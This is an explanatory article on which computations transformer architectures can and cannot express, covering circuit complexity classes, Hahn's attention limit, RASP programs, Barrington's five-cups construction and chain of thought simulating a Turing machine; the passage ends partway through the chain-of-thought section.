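# What neural network architectures can compute, and what that tells us about reading and predicting them

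## What it means for an architecture to be able to compute something

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many small arithmetic steps. Each step multiplies some inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results, applies a simple nonlinear function to the total, and passes the output on. Training sets the weights. The architecture is the fixed design of layers and the connections between them, which an engineer chooses before training starts. That choice rules out some computations, whatever values the weights later take. Theorists define an architecture's expressive power as the set of tasks for which some setting of the weights gives the right answer on every input.

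Parity is a good test case. The input is a string of 0s and 1s, and the answer is 1 if the string has an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. For example, 10110 has three 1s, so its parity is 1. Changing any single bit changes the answer, so a network must use every bit to be reliably correct.

"Can a transformer do parity?" (the transformer is the architecture behind nearly all of today's large language models) could mean three things. The first is whether some setting of the weights gets every string right. If so, parity is *expressible*. This depends only on the architecture, and a proof answers it, either by exhibiting the weights or by showing that every possible setting fails on some string. The second is whether ordinary training, on a realistic amount of data, finds such weights. If so, parity is *learnable*. This depends on the examples, their length, and the training procedure, which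 adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce error and may never reach suitable weights even if they exist. The third is whether one particular trained model has *learned* parity, which we can find out by testing it.

People often confuse the limits of an architecture with the limits of a trained model, but only the first imply the second. If no weights compute parity on all strings, no training run will produce a model that does. But a model's failure at parity is weak evidence about what its architecture can compute, since the model may never have been trained on the task. A perfect score on short strings doesn't refute an impossibility proof either, because the proof concerns strings of every length, and a model can be right on all strings of up to 30 bits and go wrong at 31.

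### One pass through a transformer

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the proofs using a definition in which a transformer takes in a sequence of tokens. In practice most tokens are fragments of words, but for parity we can treat each bit as a token. The transformer first replaces each token with a vector, a list of *d* numbers. This vector is the sum of one vector that depends on the token and another that depends on its position, so a 1 in third place and a 1 in ninetieth place start out with different vectors.

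The vectors then go through a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts. Attention comes first, and it is the only place where information moves from one position to another. From the vector at each position *i* the network computes three new ones, by multiplying it with three matrices of weights: a query *qᵢ*, a key *kᵢ* and a value *vᵢ*. The score *sᵢⱼ* measures how well the query at position *i* matches the key at position *j*. It is their dot product (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up), divided by a constant that depends on the length of the keys. A formula called softmax turns the scores into attention weights:

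αᵢⱼ = exp(*sᵢⱼ*) / (exp(*sᵢ₁*) + exp(*sᵢ₂*) + … + exp(*sᵢₙ*))

The attention weights are positive and add up to 1. For instance, scores of 3, 0 and 0 give weights of about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. The result at position *i* is the weighted average αᵢ₁*v₁* + αᵢ₂*v₂* + … + αᵢₙ*vₙ*, which the layer multiplies by one more matrix and adds to the vector already at that position. A layer usually has several such "heads" working in parallel, each with its own matrices. In a language model, each position can use only itself and earlier positions, so the network sets the scores for later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero.

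Suppose now that all the scores are equal and each value is the bit at its position. Every weight is then 1/*n*, and the average is the fraction of 1s in the string, which is 3/5, or 0.6, for 10110. Attention can therefore easily compute something close to a count. It is harder to get from the fraction to whether the number of 1s is odd or even.

The second part of the layer, the feed-forward part, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, adds constants, replaces every negative number with zero, multiplies by a second matrix, adds constants again, and adds the result to the original vector. After the last layer, the network uses the vector at the final position to produce the next token. For yes-or-no tasks such as parity, theorists have it produce a probability there instead and count one half or more as a yes. This whole computation is one pass. To write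 a longer text, the model appends the new token to its input and runs another pass for each further token. Each pass can use the tokens already written, which changes what the model can compute, so a claim about one pass need not hold for a model that writes out its steps.

This design uses the same matrices at every position, so they don't fix the length of the input. The number of layers is also constant, so a document of a hundred thousand tokens gets more parallel computation than a question of ten tokens, but no more sequential steps.

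### What universal approximation leaves open

In 1989 George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White published proofs of what is now called the universal approximation theorem. According to the theorem, a network with a single hidden layer (one layer between input and output) can approximate any continuous function of *n* numbers to within any margin of error everywhere in a bounded region, provided the layer is wide enough. Later work showed that this holds for almost any nonlinear function used in the network, as long as it isn't a polynomial.

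A neural network with one layer of *n* hidden units can compute the parity of every string of *n* bits, outputting 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. Hidden unit *k* outputs 1 if the string has at least *k* ones, and 0 otherwise. The network's output is the first unit minus the second, plus the third, and so on. If the string has three ones, the first three units are on and the total is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. If it has four, the total is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0.

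But it is correct only on strings of *n* bits. A network built this way for ten bits cannot take an eleventh, and a thousand bits need a different network with a thousand hidden units. The theorem covers a fixed number of inputs, whereas a language model has to handle inputs of different lengths with the same weights.

The theorem also sets no limit on the size of the network. Parity needs only *n* units, but a network can compute any yes-or-no function of *n* bits by using one hidden unit for each string whose answer is yes. For a hundred bits, that may take something like 10³⁰ units. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist but gives no method for finding them.

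### Circuits and four classes of task

To study what a network can do with limited resources, theorists borrow from circuit complexity, a branch of computer science that sorts tasks by the hardware they would need. An older scheme ranks languages by the grammars and simple machines that can handle them, but it suits devices that read one symbol after another. Kolaitis and Sengupta argue that a transformer is much more like a shallow circuit, because it does a lot of parallel work in a fixed number of stages.

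A circuit is a network of gates with no loops. Bits go in, each gate computes one bit from the bits it receives, and the last gate outputs the answer. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its single input. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Since any one circuit takes a fixed number of bits, theorists work with families, one circuit for each input length *n*. They require that size grow no faster than some polynomial, such as *n*² or *n*³, and usually also that a simple procedure can write out the circuit for any given *n*. Without the second requirement, the family could have a different answer built in for each length.

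Parity shows how much the type of gate matters. One way to compute it is with a layer of AND gates that test the bits (or their opposites) and feed one OR gate. If an AND gate ignores one of the bits, it accepts two strings that differ only in that bit. One of those has even parity, so the circuit makes a mistake. Each AND gate must therefore test all *n* bits, which means that it accepts exactly one string. Half of all strings have odd parity, so the circuit needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ AND gates, or 524,288 for twenty bits. With majority gates, the alternating-signs construction needs only about twenty (a majority gate becomes an "at least *k* ones" gate if some of its inputs are constants). Extra layers of AND and OR gates reduce the number, but Johan Håstad proved in 1987 that with any constant number of layers the size still grows exponentially.

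Four classes come up again and again in the literature on transformers. All of them require polynomial size.

| Class | Depth | Gates | A task in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | constant | AND, OR and NOT, with any number of inputs | Do two 1s stand next to each other anywhere in the string? |
| TC0 | constant | the same, plus majority gates | Parity |
| NC1 | grows with log *n* | AND and OR with two inputs each, and NOT | Work out the value of a nested true-or-false formula |
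| P | no separate limit | AND, OR and NOT | Compute the determinant of a matrix |

P is better known as the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, and uniform circuit families of polynomial size solve exactly the same problems. TC0 includes more than its definition suggests, such as sorting a list of numbers and multiplying two long numbers.

Each class in the table contains the one above it, but only the first step, from AC0 to TC0, is known to add anything. Miklós Ajtai in 1983, and Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser in 1984, proved that parity is not in AC0, and parity is in TC0. Nobody has proved that TC0 is smaller than NC1, or that NC1 is smaller than P. Kolaitis and Sengupta list it as open whether TC0 and P are the same class. Chen, Tal and Wang (2026) mark as a "Big Open Problem" whether anything in NEXP lies outside TC0. That sounds far easier to settle,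 because NEXP is a vastly larger class than P and includes tasks whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Their question allows the circuits for different input lengths to be unrelated. If a simple procedure must generate the circuits, Eric Allender has shown that TC0 cannot compute the permanent, a function of a matrix.

AI systems have recently proved striking results in related areas, but these don't change the table. In November 2026 Anthropic released a machine-checked proof that VP and VNP, two classes of polynomials, are different, which settles an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP problem. In the Computational Complexity blog post *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called it the year's most important result in his field, but said it supplies no technique for separating the ordinary classes. An OpenAI paper from the same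 month contained the first proof that a specific task needs general circuits whose size grows faster than the input, according to Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026). The task, checking that a list has no repeated entries, is still in AC0, because a circuit can compare all the pairs at once, in constant depth and with polynomially many gates. P versus NP was still open on December 3, when Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that readers should not expect AI to settle it soon.

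The gaps in the table carry over to transformers. It has been proved, without any assumptions, that no network whose computations stay in AC0 can compute parity. The claim that no network whose computations stay in TC0 can evaluate every true-or-false formula depends on TC0 being smaller than NC1, which most specialists believe but nobody has proved. Papers often use "cannot" for both.

### Why length must grow and precision must be stated

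No real model accepts inputs of unlimited length. Kolaitis and Sengupta mention 256,000 tokens as a typical ceiling, but they still treat length as unlimited, just as computer scientists treat a simple machine as able to read a string of any length. They do this because at any fixed length there are finitely many inputs, so a large enough table could hold all the answers and every task would be possible in principle. Whether the weights contain a method or a table starts to matter only when length grows.

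A theorem about growing input length gives the rate at which a network must grow to handle longer inputs, but not the length at which a particular model will start to fail. For a large model and an easy task, that length may be beyond any input the model will ever get. When the rate is exponential, as for parity in AC0, making the network bigger lets it handle only slightly longer inputs.

What a network can compute also depends on its precision, the number of bits it uses to store each number. A string of 300 bits has 301 possible counts of 1s, so the attention head described earlier, which averages the bits, has 301 possible averages. A number stored in 8 bits takes at most 256 values, so at least two different counts must give the same result. To distinguish all the counts in a string of *n* tokens, the network needs about log₂ *n* bits of precision, which is 10 for a thousand tokens and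 18 for 256,000. A number with unlimited digits could hold the entire input in its decimal places, which would give the network powers that no hardware can supply.

Theorists therefore state how precision grows with length, and the answer for parity depends on what they choose:

- With a constant number of bits, everything a transformer computes in one pass falls within AC0, even if its vectors get longer as the input does. Parity is impossible.
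- With a number of bits proportional to log *n*, and vectors whose length may grow polynomially, transformers reach all of TC0. Parity is possible.
- With hard attention, a simplified version in which each position draws only on its single best match, one pass stays within AC0 however many bits each number has. Parity is impossible again.

Kolaitis and Sengupta collect these results from several groups. "Possible" is weaker than it sounds here, because vectors that grow with the input require a new network for each length, as in a family of circuits. Logarithmic precision, the usual choice in the literature, probably describes models better than constant precision at the lengths people use. Numbers are stored in a fixed number of bits, but the 18 bits that logarithmic precision needs are close to what hardware offers.

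Researchers disagree about how useful these results are in practice. Some think provable limits, such as the proof that a log-precision transformer can compute only functions in TC0 in a single pass, should guide how people design models and what they expect of them. Others think trends in scale are better predictors. They use scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to past training runs, to forecast a model's error from its size and its data. Whether these laws can also predict emergent abilities, which seem to be missing in small models and present in large ones, is contested. A third group thinks training matters more than either, because an architecture can express far more than any model learns, and the data and training procedure determine which part a model learns.

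## The view that the architecture sets provable limits

The researchers who emphasize architecture most come mainly from formal language theory and complexity theory, and include William Merrill, Ashish Sabharwal, David Chiang, Michael Hahn, Lena Strobl and Dana Angluin. They start from the fact that one pass through a transformer does a lot of work in parallel but only a small, fixed number of steps in sequence. Complexity theorists have studied this kind of computation, in the form of shallow circuits, since the 1980s. A proof that no shallow circuit can do a task also covers every transformer that a shallow circuit can imitate, without anyone having to inspect the weights or even train the model. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2024) treats expressive power as a prerequisite for learning.

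### What one pass can do

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced a small programming language called RASP, whose operations match the parts of a transformer. A variable in RASP is either a sequence, with one entry per position, or a table, with one row and one column per position. `tokens` holds the input, and `indices` holds the position numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. A program can change a sequence entry by entry, for example by adding two sequences or applying a function to each entry, as the feed-forward part of a layer does. To move information between positions, a program must use `select` and `aggregate`, which together do the job of an attention head. `select` marks which positions each position will draw on, and `aggregate` averages the entries at the marked positions. RASP has no loops that run longer on longer inputs, because a transformer can't run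 more layers on longer inputs.

This program counts how often each token occurs in the input:

```
same_tok = select(tokens, tokens, ==)
hist = selector_width(same_tok)
```

The first line compares each token with every token, including itself, and marks the matches. For the input "hello" this gives a five-by-five table. The row for the first "l" has marks in the third and fourth columns, and the row for "h" has a mark only in its own column. The second line counts the marks in each row, which gives 1, 1, 2, 2, 1.

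In a transformer, the first line is an attention head whose queries and keys both encode the identity of the token, so that scores are high where tokens match and very low elsewhere. The second line, which counts the matches, is harder because attention takes averages, and the average of any number of ones is 1. To get the count, we put a marker at the start of the string and have every position attend to it as well. The head then averages values that are 1 at the marker and 0 everywhere else. For the first "l" in "hello", the head spreads its weight equally over the marker and the two "l"s, so the average is 1/3. For "h", it is 1/2. The feed-forward part divides 1 by the average and subtracts 1, which gives 2 for "l" and 1 for "h". The whole program fits in one layer with one head.

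A longer program counts, for each token, how many different tokens occur as often as it does. In "hello" the answer is 3 for "h", because "h", "e" and "o" each occur once, and 1 for "l". The program must first count how often each token occurs, so it needs a second layer. Weiss and colleagues compiled it to a design with two layers and three heads, then trained a small transformer that reached 99.9% accuracy on the task. They trained it to reproduce the program's attention patterns as well as its answers, so the experiment shows that a real transformer can implement this solution, but not whether ordinary training would find it.

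RASP programs can also reverse a string, sort a list and check that brackets balance. To check brackets, an attention head computes, at each position, the fraction of opening brackets so far minus the fraction of closing ones. The brackets balance if this number never goes below zero and is zero at the end. A second layer checks both conditions.

RASP can overstate what transformers can do, because it puts no real restriction on the feed-forward functions or on the number of bits used to store numbers. A RASP program therefore shows that information can get where it needs to go in a given number of layers, but a real network might still lack the precision to carry the program out. Andy Yang and David Chiang later defined C-RASP, a restricted version based on counting, and proved that it can express everything a softmax transformer can do with constant precision and attention only to earlier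 positions. Others have compiled RASP programs into working weights.

### From a transformer to a circuit

To prove limits, theorists show that circuits can imitate any transformer. Yiding Hao, Dana Angluin and Robert Frank did this for hard attention in 2022, and Merrill and Sabharwal, in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), did it for softmax attention with a number of bits proportional to log *n*. The argument is simple enough to give in full if we fix the length of the vectors.

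The main tool is the lookup table. A number with 10 bits has 1,024 possible values, so any function of two such numbers has a table of about a million rows. A circuit can store the table with one AND gate per row, which recognizes the inputs for that row, and one OR gate for each bit of the output. The depth is constant. If the numbers have a fixed multiple of log₂ *n* bits, the number of rows is polynomial in *n*, so the table is small enough for TC0 and even for AC0. The circuit for length *n* then works as follows:

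1. The starting vector at position *i* depends only on the token there and on *i* itself. The circuit looks it up.
2. The score *sᵢⱼ* depends on the vectors at two positions. The circuit has one table for each pair of positions, *n*² in total, and uses them all at once.
3. Softmax needs exp(*sᵢⱼ*), which is another lookup, and then the sum of *n* such numbers.
4. More tables divide by the sum and multiply by the values. The circuit then adds up *n* products to get the weighted average.
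5. The feed-forward part turns one vector into another, which takes a single lookup for each position.

Adding *n* numbers is the only operation here that tables can't handle, because a table for a thousand numbers at once would be astronomically large. A circuit of majority gates can add 1,000 numbers of 8 bits each by using one gate for each possible total *T* from 0 to 255,000. The gate for *T* outputs 1 if the sum is at least *T*. Each bit connects to every gate as many times as its place value, so the top bit of an 8-bit number gets 128 connections to each gate. The total is exactly *T* if the gate for *T* is on and the gate for *T* + 1 is off. This takes about 255,000 gates, all working at the same time.

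Each transformer layer therefore takes a constant number of circuit layers. The number of transformer layers is also constant, so the whole circuit has constant depth and polynomial size, which puts the transformer in TC0. Changing the weights changes the entries in the tables but not the circuit's size or depth, so the result holds for every model with this design, regardless of training.

### How attention and precision change the class

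The circuit needs majority gates only because of the sum in steps 3 and 4. Hard attention has no sum, so the circuit only has to find the largest of *n* scores. It can compare all pairs at once, then use AND gates to check which score wins every comparison. The whole computation therefore stays in AC0.

Constant precision also leads to AC0, but for a different reason. *Encoder–Decoder Transformers* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a tiny number format that can store 8 and 10 but not 9, and rounds 9 down to 8. If a network adds up ones in this format, it gets to 8 and stays there, however many ones are left. To imitate the sum, a circuit only has to check whether there is at least one 1, at least two, and so on up to at least eight. It can check for eight ones with an AND gate for every group of eight positions. The number of gates is polynomial in *n*, and none of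 them has to be a majority gate.

These are upper bounds, and a transformer might fall well short of them. In some cases, theorists know exactly what a design can compute. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* (Li and Cotterell, 2025) settles the case of transformers with fixed precision, softmax, no position vectors, and attention only to strictly earlier positions. These transformers recognize exactly the patterns that a simple state machine can recognize without ever returning to a state it has left. They can check whether a string contains an *a*, later a *b*, and later a *c*, because the machine only moves forward. They can't compute parity, because the machine has to switch back and forth between odd and even. They also can't check whether two 1s are next to each other, because a 0 after a lone 1 sends the machine back to the start. In the paper's experiments,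 trained transformers generalized to longer strings on the patterns in this class and failed on the others.

| Attention | Bits per number | One pass stays within | How close it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, or an equal average over tied best matches | Proportional to log *n* | TC0 | All of TC0, if the vectors may grow with *n* |
| Softmax, or an equal average over tied best matches | Constant | AC0 | All of AC0, if the vectors may grow with *n* |
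| Softmax, earlier positions only, no position vectors | Constant | A small part of AC0 | Exactly the patterns Li and Cotterell describe |
| Single best match | Any | AC0 | Less than AC0 |
| Single best match (the latest, if tied), earlier positions only, no position vectors | Any | A small part of AC0 | Exactly the patterns that can do without an operator for unlimited repetition |

More numerical precision doesn't always let a transformer compute more. Ahvonen and colleagues compare two versions of the original transformer design, which has one stack of layers to read the input and another to write the output. Neither version has position vectors. With fixed precision, the model can check whether the input has exactly five *a*s, because rounding preserves small counts, but it can't check whether there are more *a*s than *b*s. With unlimited precision and average-hard attention, it can compare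 the two counts but can't check for exactly five *a*s, because its averages depend only on the proportions of the tokens. Five *a*s in ten tokens give the same averages as fifty in a hundred.

### Hahn's argument and the case of parity

Michael Hahn proved the best-known limit on softmax attention in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019). The proof relies on how little one token can change an average over many tokens, rather than on circuits.

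Take a string of 1,000 bits, 500 of them ones, and a head that gives all positions equal weight. The average is 0.5. Change one 0 to a 1, and it becomes 0.501. Unequal weights don't help much if the scores are bounded. If every score is between −1 and 1, no position can get more than about 0.0073 of the weight at this length. The vector at the changed position may change completely, but in the next layer it is only one of 1,000 vectors, so it again moves every other average by something like a thousandth. The feed-forward part can magnify the difference, but only up to a factor that the weights fix. Since the number of layers is fixed, the total magnification is at most some constant *K*, and changing one token moves the output by at most *K*/*n*. (This assumes that the network doesn't read off its answer at the changed token.)

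Changing any one bit of a string changes its parity. Suppose a network must output at least 0.9 for "odd" and at most 0.1 for "even", and that *K* is 100. Changing one bit must then move the output by at least 0.8, but at 126 tokens it can move the output by at most 100/126, or about 0.79. The network must therefore fail on some string of every length from 126 bits up. The same reasoning rules out any task in which a single token can decide the answer at every length.

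In a July 2025 tutorial, which Barcelo, Chiang and colleagues, in *Theory of Neural Language Models*, include in their seminar report, David Chiang listed the assumptions behind the result:

- The attention weights come from softmax.
- The position vectors stay within a fixed range, however long the input is.
- The functions that work on one position at a time can magnify a small difference only by a fixed factor.
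- There is a minimum gap between the outputs for "yes" and "no".

Most of these assumptions are fairly realistic. The third, for example, holds if layer normalization, the step in real transformers that rescales each vector to a standard size, adds a small constant to the number it divides by. Strobl and colleagues know of no implementation that doesn't. The weakness is that *K* can be very large. Softmax is exponential, so if one token's score is 20 points higher than all the others, that token gets 99.9% of the weight even among 256,000 tokens. Models can therefore pick out a single word in a long document, and the *K*/*n* bound doesn't prevent this until the input is hundreds of millions of tokens long. Parity is harder because the answer depends on every bit, so the head can't ignore any of them.

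Transformers can compute parity, although people often summarize these results as "transformers can't compute parity". Parity is in TC0, so the circuit argument doesn't exclude it for a transformer with logarithmic precision. In 2022 Chiang and Peter Cholak constructed transformers that compute parity for strings of any length. For position *i* in a string of length *n*, their position vectors contain *i*/*n* and (−1)ⁱ. In the first construction, one head averages the bits of a string with *k* ones, so that every position has the number *k*/*n*. Each position compares this with its own *i*/*n*, and the feed-forward part outputs 1/*n* at position *k* and 0 at all others. Two more heads then average these outputs, one giving most of its weight to even positions and the other to odd positions. If the first average is larger, *k* is even, and if the second is larger, *k* is odd.

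The difference between the two averages is at most about 2/*n*², which is 0.000002 for 1,000 tokens. The output is always on the correct side of one half, but the margin shrinks as the string gets longer, so there is no minimum gap and Hahn's result doesn't apply. Chiang and Cholak's second construction restores the gap by using layer normalization with no added constant, which scales up even a tiny difference to full size and violates Hahn's third assumption. According to Chiang's tutorial, a very large number of the designs in this literature work around one of Hahn's assumptions.

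These constructions don't show whether training finds such weights. Strobl and colleagues report an experiment in which transformers failed to learn parity even on strings of 2 to 50 bits.

### Five cups

Suppose someone puts a ball under one of two cups and swaps the cups repeatedly. The ball's final position depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd or even, so finding it is the parity problem. Tracking the ball is harder with three or four cups, but constant-depth circuits with majority gates can still do it. Most complexity theorists believe that these circuits can't do it with five cups.

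The five cups start in the order ABCDE. Swapping the first and second cups gives BACDE. Swapping the second and fifth then gives BECDA, and swapping the first and second again gives EBCDA. Counting how often each swap occurs isn't enough to find the final arrangement, because the order of the swaps matters. From ABCDE, swapping places 1 and 2 and then places 2 and 3 gives BCADE, but the same swaps in the opposite order give CABDE. There are only 120 possible arrangements, so a machine that reads one swap at a time needs just 120 states. It is harder to find the final arrangement without going through the swaps one by one.

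In 1989 David Barrington proved that this problem is as hard as any in NC1. He showed how to turn any nested true-or-false formula into a sequence of shuffles of five cups. The shuffles put every cup back where it started if the formula is false, and move the cups around in a particular cycle if it is true.

The key step is AND. Suppose one sequence of shuffles moves the cups along the cycle 1→2→3→4→5→1 if the formula *F* is true, and leaves them in place otherwise. Another does the same for *G* with the cycle 1→3→5→4→2→1. The construction runs the *F* sequence, the *G* sequence, the *F* sequence backwards, and the *G* sequence backwards. If only one formula is true, its backward sequence undoes its forward one, and the cups end up where they started. If both are true, the cups move along 1→3→2→5→4→1. Renumbering the cups turns this cycle into any other cycle of five, so the construction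 can use it as the input for the next AND. NOT needs only one extra shuffle at the end, and OR is a combination of AND and NOT.

Each level of nesting makes the sequence four times as long, so a formula whose nesting depth is proportional to log *n* becomes a sequence of length polynomial in *n*. With four cups, the method fails after a few levels, because combining shuffles this way eventually leaves every cup in place, whatever the inputs.

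Suppose a transformer with logarithmic precision could track five cups through any number of swaps in one pass. A constant-depth circuit can simulate the transformer, so tracking cups would be in TC0. Barrington's construction would then put every NC1 task in TC0, making the two classes equal. So if TC0 is smaller than NC1, no such transformer exists, whatever its weights.

As of early December 2026, nobody had settled whether TC0 is smaller than NC1. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* (2026), OpenAI's recent proof shows that checking a list for repeats needs at least *n*(log *n*)ᵃ gates for some positive constant *a*. Separating TC0 from NC1 would require proving that some NC1 task needs more than polynomially many gates in constant-depth circuits with majority gates. Known bounds are far below this. Even for circuits with two layers of threshold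 gates (majority gates whose inputs can have different weights), the best lower bound stayed below *n*² for a decade, until Chen, Tal and Wang raised it above *n*² in March 2026.

Strobl and colleagues list several other tasks that are probably out of reach, each with its own condition:

| Task | Outside TC0, and so beyond one log-precision pass, if |
|---|---|
| Track five objects through a series of swaps | TC0 is smaller than NC1 |
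| Work out the value of a nested true-or-false formula | TC0 is smaller than NC1 |
| Decide whether a path connects two points in a network | NC1 is smaller than L, the class of tasks that need only logarithmic memory |
| Decide whether a given grammar generates a given sentence | L is smaller than P |
| Compute the permanent of a matrix | No condition: Eric Allender proved it |

A phrase such as "the child of the enemy of Ann" has a structure similar to the cups example, since each relationship word moves us from one person to another. Researchers have also used puzzles about moving objects to test whether language models keep track of a changing situation.

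But the limit may appear only on very long inputs. The order of the swaps matters, but we can group them as we like, so a network can compose neighbouring pairs of swaps in its first layer, pairs of pairs in its second, and so on. To compose two arrangements, the feed-forward part needs a table of 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries. After 18 layers, each result covers 262,144 swaps, more than fit in a typical context window of 256,000 tokens. So a model with several dozen layers has enough depth to track five cups through any input that fits in that window, even if the conjecture is true. The conjecture only rules out a network with a fixed number of layers that works at every length.

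### Limits that need no conjecture

Some lower bounds come from counting how much information can pass through a layer, and don't depend on unproved beliefs about circuits. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) contains an early one, for a task that takes two lookups. The prompt lists two tables, *g* and *f*, and then an item *x*, and the answer is *f*(*g*(*x*)). For instance, *g* might give each employee's manager and *f* the city where each person lives, and the question might be which city Ann's manager lives in. With a single layer, the last position has to collect information about *f* before the manager has been identified, so it can't select the right entry and would have to collect something about all of them.

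The proof treats the layer as a conversation between three people. Faye knows *f*, Grace knows *g*, and Xavier knows *x*. They can imitate the layer if Faye and Grace each work out their share of the averages and send it to Xavier. Faye's message is about *Hdp* bits long, where *H* is the number of heads, *d* the length of the vectors and *p* the number of bits per number. Writing out a random table *f* with *n* entries takes *n* log₂ *n* bits. If Faye's message is *R* bits short of that, Xavier gives a wrong answer with probability at least *R*/(3*n* log₂ *n*). For example, a table of 1,000 entries takes about 10,000 bits, so if Faye sends only 5,000, Xavier is wrong at least one time in six. She could use those bits to send half of the table, which would leave Xavier guessing half the time, so the lowest possible error rate is between one in six and one in two.

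For a layer with 32 heads, vectors of 4,096 numbers and 16 bits per number, *Hdp* is about 2.1 million bits, so this bound has no effect on tables with fewer than about 125,000 entries.

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, extended the idea to several layers and proved the first unconditional lower bound for transformers with any constant number of layers. Their task is a chain of table lookups, each depending on the result of the one before. They proved that a transformer with *L* layers can't do a chain of length *L* if *Hdp* is at most *n* to the power 2⁻⁴ᴸ. The result applies to decoders, the type of transformer behind today's chatbots, in which no position can use information from later positions. The vectors computed at the tables' positions therefore can't depend on a question that comes later, and each vector can carry only a limited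 number of bits forward.

This restriction makes the proof possible. If every position could use every other, a bound of this sort would imply new lower bounds for constant-depth circuits with majority gates, and researchers have made little progress on those for decades.

The theorem requires inputs that are extremely long relative to the model's width. The exponent is 1/16 for one layer and 1/256 for two. The theorem would cover the single layer with *Hdp* of 2.1 million only if the input had around 10¹⁰¹ tokens. It also applies only if *L* is no more than roughly log log *n*, which is about 4 for an input of 256,000 tokens. Chen, Peng and Wu present their result as a theoretical justification for experiments in which transformers got rapidly worse at multi-digit multiplication and logic puzzles as the number of steps grew. The theorem does show that each layer adds only a limited number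 of dependent steps once the input is long enough. But the models in such experiments are far too wide for the theorem to apply, so something else must explain why they failed.

### The parallelism tradeoff

Merrill and Sabharwal argue that any model people can train at a massive scale, transformer or not, will probably have limits similar to the transformer's. Transformers are in TC0, they argue, for the same reason that they are fast to train. During training, the hardware processes all positions in a text at once, and the number of steps that must run one after another doesn't grow with the length of the text. Constant depth and polynomial size describe this mathematically. They call the result the parallelism tradeoff, meaning that the easier it is to spread a network's work over many processors, the fewer inherently sequential tasks it can do in one pass.

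This argument is about what engineers are likely to build and isn't offered as a theorem. It is strongest if parallel training requires constant depth. But the cup problem needs only about log₂ *n* rounds, or 18 for 256,000 tokens, and a design that took 18 rounds instead of one might still train fast enough. In his 2025 tutorial, Merrill described several ways to get more sequential power, including letting the model write out intermediate steps, repeating its layers, and replacing some of the attention with recurrence. These methods give up very different amounts of parallelism.

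The theorists themselves claim less about prediction. In their survey, Strobl and colleagues hoped that the field would eventually show whether the failures that theory predicts occur in practice and which new designs are worth trying. They noted that the papers they covered addressed neither question. Barcelo and colleagues put both questions on the agenda of their 2025 seminar, and wrote that a unified theory of what transformers can and can't do was not yet in sight.

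## How written steps, extra depth and recurrence move the limits

For each remedy in Merrill's tutorial, theorists have worked out which additional tasks the network can solve and how much parallel computation it loses.

### A Turing machine written out in tokens

Researchers call the tokens that a language model writes before its answer a chain of thought. The model runs one pass for each of these tokens, which makes the cups easy to track. It reads the list of swaps, writes the arrangement after the first swap, then the one after the second, and so on. Each pass only has to fetch the latest arrangement and the next swap, then look up the result in a table with 1,200 rows, one for each combination of the 120 arrangements and 10 possible swaps.

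Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that the same idea works for any Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. A Turing machine has a tape of cells that hold one symbol each, a head that sits on one cell at a time, and a fixed list of rules. The machine's current state and the symbol under the head determine which rule applies, and that rule gives the symbol to write, the direction to move, and the next state. A Turing machine can carry out any algorithm, though it may take many more steps than an ordinary computer.

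The tape changes as the machine runs, but a model can't change the tokens it has already written. Each written token therefore records just one step: the symbol the machine wrote, the move it made, and its new state. To produce the next token, the network does the following, as Merrill set out in the tutorial that Barcelo and colleagues include:

1. An attention head finds the current cell by adding up all the moves so far, counting +1 for right and −1 for left.
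2. Another head looks for the last step at which the machine was on that cell, and fetches the symbol it wrote there. If there was no such step, the symbol comes from the input.
3. The feed-forward part looks up the rule for this state and symbol, and the network writes the result as a new token.

Take a tiny machine that adds 1 to a binary number. The number has its lowest digit first, so "10" means 1 and "01" means 2. Cell 0 holds a start marker, and the head begins on cell 1. The machine has two states, *carry* and *return*, and four rules (this example uses a single tape, whereas Merrill and Sabharwal keep the input on a tape of its own):

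- In *carry*, on a 1: write 0, move right, stay in *carry*.
- In *carry*, on a 0: write 1, move left, switch to *return*.
- In *return*, on a digit: write the same digit again, move left, stay in *return*.
- In *return*, on the start marker: stop.

With the input "10", the model writes four tokens:

| Step | Moves so far | Cell | Symbol on it | State | Token the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
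| 1 | none | 1 | 1, from the input | *carry* | write 0, right, *carry* |
| 2 | +1 | 2 | 0, from the input | *carry* | write 1, left, *return* |
| 3 | +1 −1 | 1 | 0, from step 1 | *return* | write 0, left, *return* |
| 4 | +1 −1 −1 | 0 | start marker, from the input | *return* | stop |

The tape now reads "01", which is 2. At step 3, the input token for cell 1 is still a 1. If the head fetched that 1 instead of the 0 from step 1, the machine would write the 1 back and end with "11", which is 3.

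Attention complicates the first two operations because it computes averages, not sums. If the moves add up to 3, the average is 3/7 at the seventh token and 3/9 at the ninth, so two visits to the same cell give different numbers. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by pairing each average with 1/7 or 1/9. The pairs (3/7, 1/7) and (3/9, 1/9) point in the same direction, so layer normalization turns them into the same vector. Two of these normalized vectors have a dot product of 1 only if they represent the same cell.

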